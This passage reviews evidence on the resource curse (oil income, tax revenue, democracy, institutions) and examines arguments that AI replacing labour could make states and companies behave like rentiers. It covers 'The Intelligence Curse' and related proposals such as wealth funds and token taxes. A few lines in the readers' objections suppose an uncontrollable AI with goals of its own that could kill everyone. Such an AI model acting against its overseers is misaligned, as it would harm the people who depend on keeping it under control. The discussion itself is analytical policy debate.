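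There is decent evidence that resource income lowers tax revenue. Nusrat Molla, quoted by Princeton's Andlinger Center (2026), says tax revenue falls by 0.2 percent of GDP for every 1 percent of GDP that a country earns from resources. Cassidy's geological estimates also show that oil reduces tax revenue as a share of GDP. Masi and colleagues (2024) found that rents from resources concentrated in a few places, such as oil and minerals, weaken a state's ability to raise taxes, except where institutions constrain the executive.

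Low taxes may also result from a contest inside the government, rather than from a ruler's effort to keep the public quiet. *Power fragmentation and the resource curse* (Arezki and Rota-Graziosi, 2026) describes a minister of mines who wants to attract investors with tax breaks, which the minister of finance tries to stop. Where the mining minister shared a birthplace or ethnicity with the country's leader, the state gave up more revenue through tax breaks and collected less tax overall.

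It is harder to show that people demand less of a government because they pay less tax. Most studies of democracy test only its direct relationship with oil, so they can't separate the effect of low taxes from that of patronage.

### Oil and democracy

Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in 2001 that oil hinders democracy. In his 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, he found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, which is mainly a claim about dictatorships surviving rather than democracies collapsing.

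Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies could not separate the effect of oil from the effects of other lasting features of oil countries. They assembled data going back to 1800 and tested whether countries became less democratic as their own oil income rose. In their main regression of 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually, and only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher.

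Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reproduced the main regression exactly but argued that most of those two centuries have little to do with the theory. No country produced any oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person a year (in 2007 dollars). Foreign companies also kept most of the rents until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced better contracts on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Until then, many oil countries were not fully rentier states.

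From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil in Haber and Menaldo's regression change at a break year, and found it significantly negative for every break year they tried from 1982 to 1990. They also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo's country histories lacked a control group. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more.

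The reply is more persuasive about timing than about size. In one version with a break in 1980, a one-standard-deviation increase in oil income ($2,618 per person) lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think these figures understate the effect on dictatorships, because the regressions also include democracies, where oil seems to make no difference. They acknowledge they can't prove that the transfer of rents to governments caused the change.

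Another possible explanation is the oil countries' region. Six of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross follow as significant producers from 1960 on lie on the Persian Gulf, and some other feature of that region might have kept them from becoming democracies. Their regressions control for the spread of democracy within regions. In Smith's comparison, 16 of the 32 resource-poor countries in Africa and the Middle East that were not democracies in 1970 had become democracies by 2008, compared with none of the eight newly resource-rich ones. The numbers are small, but the pattern is consistent with oil keeping dictatorships in place.

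Cassidy also found that oil reduces democracy and that ordinary regressions understate the effect, because better-governed countries tend to produce more of their oil. Countries with more favorable geology also had larger Muslim populations in 1950, and controlling for this makes the estimated effect smaller but still negative. The basins were unrelated to democracy before the world produced much oil, which supports a causal interpretation. Cassidy concluded that there is a political resource curse but not an economic one.

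### Conditions before extraction

The political harm seems to depend on how a country was governed before the money arrived. In Cassidy's data, oil did the most damage to democracy and tax collection in countries that had few limits on executive power between 1950 and 1965. These countries also gained the most income from oil. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, offers an explanation using a formal model in which leaders who faced no constraints before a windfall have little reason to accept any afterward.

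The evidence on economic development is more mixed. Hodler, Lechner and Raschky (2023), in *Institutions and the resource curse: New insights from causal machine learning*, studied 3,800 districts in sub-Saharan Africa. Mining brought more development and less conflict where institutions were stronger, but the effects of a rise in world mineral prices varied little with institutions.

Molla, Levin and Weber (2026), in *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps*, built a mathematical model of how extraction affects a region's economy. In the model, public institutions turn resource income into schools, roads and other services that other industries need. But extraction also weakens those institutions, so less of the money reaches public services. A region that has plenty of human and social capital before extraction (roughly, its people's skills and their ties to one another) can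 keep a varied economy, while one that starts with little becomes steadily more dependent on extraction. A fall in commodity prices can also push a region from a varied economy into dependence, which may persist after prices recover.

The model shows how such a trap could work, but the weakening of institutions is one of its assumptions, so it is not further evidence that this happens. Smith's data allow a partial test of the model's prediction about starting conditions. Among countries with similar incomes, those with more schooling in 1950 seemed to gain more from resources, but the result was not robust. Poorer countries gained more than richer ones, at least in GDP per person.

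## The analogy between resource wealth and AI, since 2025

Writers who compare AI to oil draw mainly on the idea of the rentier state. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI able to do most people's jobs would make today's rich countries resemble rentier states. States and companies that earned their money from AI would lose the incentive to invest in people, an effect they call the intelligence curse.

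### The argument in steps

Drago and Laine's argument begins with AI replacing labor. They expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff, because AI will do the same work for much less money, and then to lay off more senior people as the systems improve. Companies that hold back would lose to competitors that automate. Robots would later replace manual workers too. Regulation, unions and skeptical managers could slow the process.

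A government now taxes what people earn, so it gains when they become more productive, which gives it a financial reason to build schools and run reliable courts. Companies pay well because they need skilled staff. Once AI does the work, companies would earn their revenue from AI systems, and governments would earn theirs by taxing those companies. Drago and Laine expect AI developers to become the new rentiers, collecting a share of nearly everything the economy produces.

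Spending on people would no longer bring a return. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to fund the schools. People would lose their wages and much of their bargaining power, since neither employers nor governments would need their work. A country could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income, but Drago and Laine think it might then fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI.

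This last point comes from a wider view of history, in which technology determines what kinds of society can compete. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small warrior elite, and power spread once iron could equip whole armies. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such pressures, but they expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run. Part of their argument therefore doesn't depend on evidence of a resource curse.

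### Country cases and references

Drago and Laine name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman as rentier states. Their main example of failure is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals, while an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example fits their mechanism badly, because unmined minerals bring in no revenue that could free a government from needing taxpayers. Mining does supply about a third of the state's revenue, but the World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote attributes the country's crisis to conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

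They take a better comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents slightly above $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. The size of the rents therefore did not determine how these two governments treated their people. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

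Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI. Such a government could detect nearly every threat early and put down uprisings with cheap drones. Even a ruler who had bought the public off could return to repression later.

Norway is the exception they take most seriously. It gets about 30 percent of state revenue from oil, and its wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They attribute Norway's success to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had built before it found oil, and they doubt that many countries could copy its example.

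The other escape they describe is to diversify the economy, so that the state needs its people's work again. Oil states have a reason to do this because oil runs out and the world is moving to other energy sources. Drago's earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI would provide no such reason, because it doesn't run out and each new model is more capable than the last.

The series does not cite Sachs and Warner. It cites two works by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson for the claim that resource-rich countries grow more slowly and have more poverty. Both works are about how institutions shape long-run prosperity, and neither tests the resource curse. For the claim about incentives, the series cites Terry Lynn Karl and Miguel Centeno, who studied where states get their revenue.

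Drago later quoted Karl and Centeno at length in an online discussion. Karl argues that the source of a state's revenue shapes what the state becomes. Centeno describes how Peru's sales of guano, a fertilizer, allowed its government to drop an unpopular tax in 1855 and put off modernizing its finances. This work suits the AI argument much better than growth regressions would. But in one of the quoted passages, Karl makes an exception for countries that had built a substantial state before their export boom, and most rich democracies already have such a state.

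### Remedies

The remedies partly follow from these two escapes. To keep people's work valuable, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and to make it cheap enough for individuals and small firms to own. Each person might eventually have AI agents that earn income for them. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

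To strengthen institutions, they propose campaign finance reform, anti-corruption laws and faster courts and legislatures. They also want technical defenses against AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks, partly because they fear that a catastrophe would lead governments to put all advanced AI under central control.

They suggest creating a public wealth fund if many people do lose their economic value. The fund would hold stakes in highly automated companies and pay a fixed percentage to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders has similarly proposed a 50 percent public stake in the major AI companies worth about $7 trillion, citing the funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that these companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Norway's fund also differs in that it turns oil income into shares in other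 businesses, which spreads the risk, whereas a fund made up of AI shares would lose value just when AI revenue fell.

### Other versions of the analogy

Like *The Intelligence Curse*, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) uses rentier states as a warning. The paper describes how people could lose influence without any sudden AI takeover. It argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes and to work as soldiers, police and officials. It uses oil states as an example of what happens when the need for taxes weakens.

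AI could weaken the other kinds of dependence too. Even a dictator with oil has to keep the army loyal, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated security forces would have less to fear from disloyalty or refusal. On this account, the danger is greater than it was in the oil states, because their rulers still needed some of their people. The history of those states therefore can't fully test the argument.

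Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use the analogy to support a tax on AI use. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and call this the resource curse. The poverty claim is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman, and Drago and Laine describe Oman's public services as a success.

They propose adding a percentage to the price of AI services, which companies often sell by the token, a small chunk of text. They want governments to pass the tax before the incentive to pass it disappears. A new AI tax could make matters worse if revenue from AI is what makes governments neglect people, but they would tax only final consumption, so the revenue would still depend on customers having money to spend.

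### Comparing the argument with the evidence

Drago and Laine expect output to rise while most people lose out, so a finding that resource-rich countries grow more slowly does not directly support their argument, even if it is correct. Jeffrey Frankel, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, still defends the finding. He estimates from 113 countries that growth between 1970 and 2024 was 0.9 percent a year lower in a country where fuels and minerals made up half of exports than in one without resources. A similar effect from AI would contradict the boom that Drago and Laine predict.

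Drago and Laine's argument depends on governments neglecting schooling when their money comes from elsewhere, and the evidence is mostly against this. Sachs and Warner found no clear effect of resource exports on schooling, and Smith found that schooling rose in poorer countries after oil production took off. Drago and Laine could answer that oil states still had some use for educated workers, while a fully automated economy would have none. That may be right, but it rests on how AI would work rather than on the record of oil states.

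The claim that governments would answer less to citizens has better support. Oil lowers tax revenue and seems to help dictatorships survive. But Andersen and Ross found no such effect in democracies, and Cassidy found the most political damage in countries where rulers already faced few limits. Drago and Laine also write that resource-rich countries tend to end up with worse institutions, but this association largely disappeared when Alexeev and Conrad compared oil countries with more suitable ones.

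All of this evidence is about states. The prediction that companies would stop investing in their workers has no counterpart in the resource curse literature, and it depends on whether AI replaces those workers.

### Differences between oil and AI

Oil does not replace teachers or accountants. An oil state can neglect its workforce, but those workers could still produce something, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes their hypothesis as one in which every industry comes to resemble resource extraction, because owners of capital can rent AI workers instead of hiring people. For Drago and Laine, this makes the intelligence curse stronger than the resource curse. The same difference makes oil states a weaker guide to the effects of AI, since none of them had a population whose work was worth nothing.

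A country can tax its oil because the oil stays where it is, but AI income moves easily across borders. Irwin and colleagues point out that technology companies already avoid tax by assigning their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign company runs the AI, charges local businesses a tax-deductible license fee and books the profit abroad. In the long run, ordinary corporate tax and a requirement to do some of the computing in the country both raised almost nothing from the AI profits. A tax on robots was easy to administer, but it fell on the competitive, low-profit part of automation. A levy on the AI company's local revenue was the best way to raise money. Without one, such a country could lose its wage tax revenue and gain little in return, leaving its government poor rather than a rentier.

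*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic and predicts that AI will increase output and so raise tax revenue without higher tax rates, and that governments can spend this revenue on better public services. This assumes that the new income can be taxed where governments need the revenue. Even if it can, the prediction does not answer the objection of Drago and Laine, who accept that governments could afford such spending but doubt that they would choose it.

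Competition could also erode the rents. One reader of Drago's first essay argued that an AI company can't live off its position the way an oil field's owner can, because rivals keep making better or cheaper products and it has to spend everything on keeping up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, mentions Chinese competition and a struggle for profitability among the pressures on OpenAI and Anthropic. Drago expected the same few companies to stay in control. If he is wrong, more of the gain goes to whoever buys AI services, and the developers look less like rentiers. Workers could still lose their jobs, perhaps sooner, because the AI replacing them would be cheaper.

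Rich democracies would also already have courts, elections and welfare systems when AI arrived, whereas many oil states were poor and weakly governed when the oil money arrived. Another reader similarly argued that it is easier never to build a school than to close one that people already use. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided political harm after finding oil. But Drago and Laine still don't trust institutions to last indefinitely once the incentives behind them are gone. Norway is only a partial test of this, because its government has always had a working population to tax as well.

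### An AI version of Dutch disease

Drago and Laine do not argue that AI would cause a form of Dutch disease, and the original mechanism would not easily apply to AI. Dutch disease works through rising wages, whereas AI that replaces workers should push wages down. Something closer to Dutch disease could happen earlier, while most people still had jobs, if an AI boom raised the cost of engineers and electricity for other industries.

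Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*, reports a different worry about dependence on AI. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg." She warned that if investors lost confidence and pulled out, it could cause financial trouble elsewhere. This worry is closer to van der Ploeg and Poelhekke's argument about volatility than to Dutch disease.

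### Readers' objections

When the series appeared online, one reader rejected the standard story of the resource curse, arguing that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. Drago replied with the passages from Karl and Centeno, and noted that Karl's work had nearly 5,000 citations. The passages explain how oil revenue could weaken a state, but they don't address the objection about whether anyone has isolated the effect. Studies that follow the same countries over time, such as Smith's, are a better answer, but they support only part of the standard story.

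The same reader doubted that AI would stay under anyone's control. The reader argued that an AI able to do every job could also do the work of companies capable of making weapons, so it would already be dangerous, and who collects the rent would be the wrong worry. The authors answered that they expect AI to keep improving past that stage and that they devote a section to preventing catastrophes. They said the intelligence curse never happens if an uncontrollable AI kills everyone first, but they consider it reckless to prepare for only one of the two dangers. Drago answered a similar objection, that AI might have goals of its own, by saying that the analogy is about the incentives AI creates for its owners, who will try to build systems that obey them.

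Others thought economic pressure works too slowly to matter much, and that a coup or mass propaganda using AI was more likely. The authors replied that coups become easier once the economy no longer needs most people.

One objection was that cheap AI labor would also make it cheap to give people a good life, so a few powerful people who cared even slightly about others might be enough to provide it. This is a real gap in the argument, because Drago and Laine say much more about the falling return on helping people than about the falling cost. But everyone would still depend on the goodwill of those few, which Drago and Laine explicitly warn against in the series.

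### How far rich states are from living on AI

Drago and Laine suggest that one sign of the curse taking hold would be rich countries' revenue starting to look like that of resource states. They compare the share of public revenue from corporate taxes in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with the share from resources elsewhere.

| Source of revenue | Share |
|---|---|
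| Corporate taxes, average OECD country (2022) | 11.5% |
| Oil, Norway | about 30% |
| Mining, Democratic Republic of Congo | about a third |
| Oil, Saudi Arabia | 75% |

Personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mostly on work, bring in roughly half of tax revenue in the average OECD country. Corporate taxes bring in 11.5 percent, and that includes taxes on companies of every kind, not just those that make or use AI. Saudi Arabia gets three quarters of its revenue from oil. For OECD corporate taxes to reach that share, they would have to grow about 23-fold if other taxes stayed the same, and about tenfold even if personal income taxes and social security contributions disappeared.

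The change could be quick if AI replaced workers quickly. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labor taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε · (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, for example, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when capital owners receive 40 percent of income, but less than 10 percent when they receive 90 percent.

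However, revenue shares alone would not show that governments had begun to neglect people. Norway's share from oil is close to Congo's share from mining, yet Drago and Laine use Norway as their best case and Congo as their worst.
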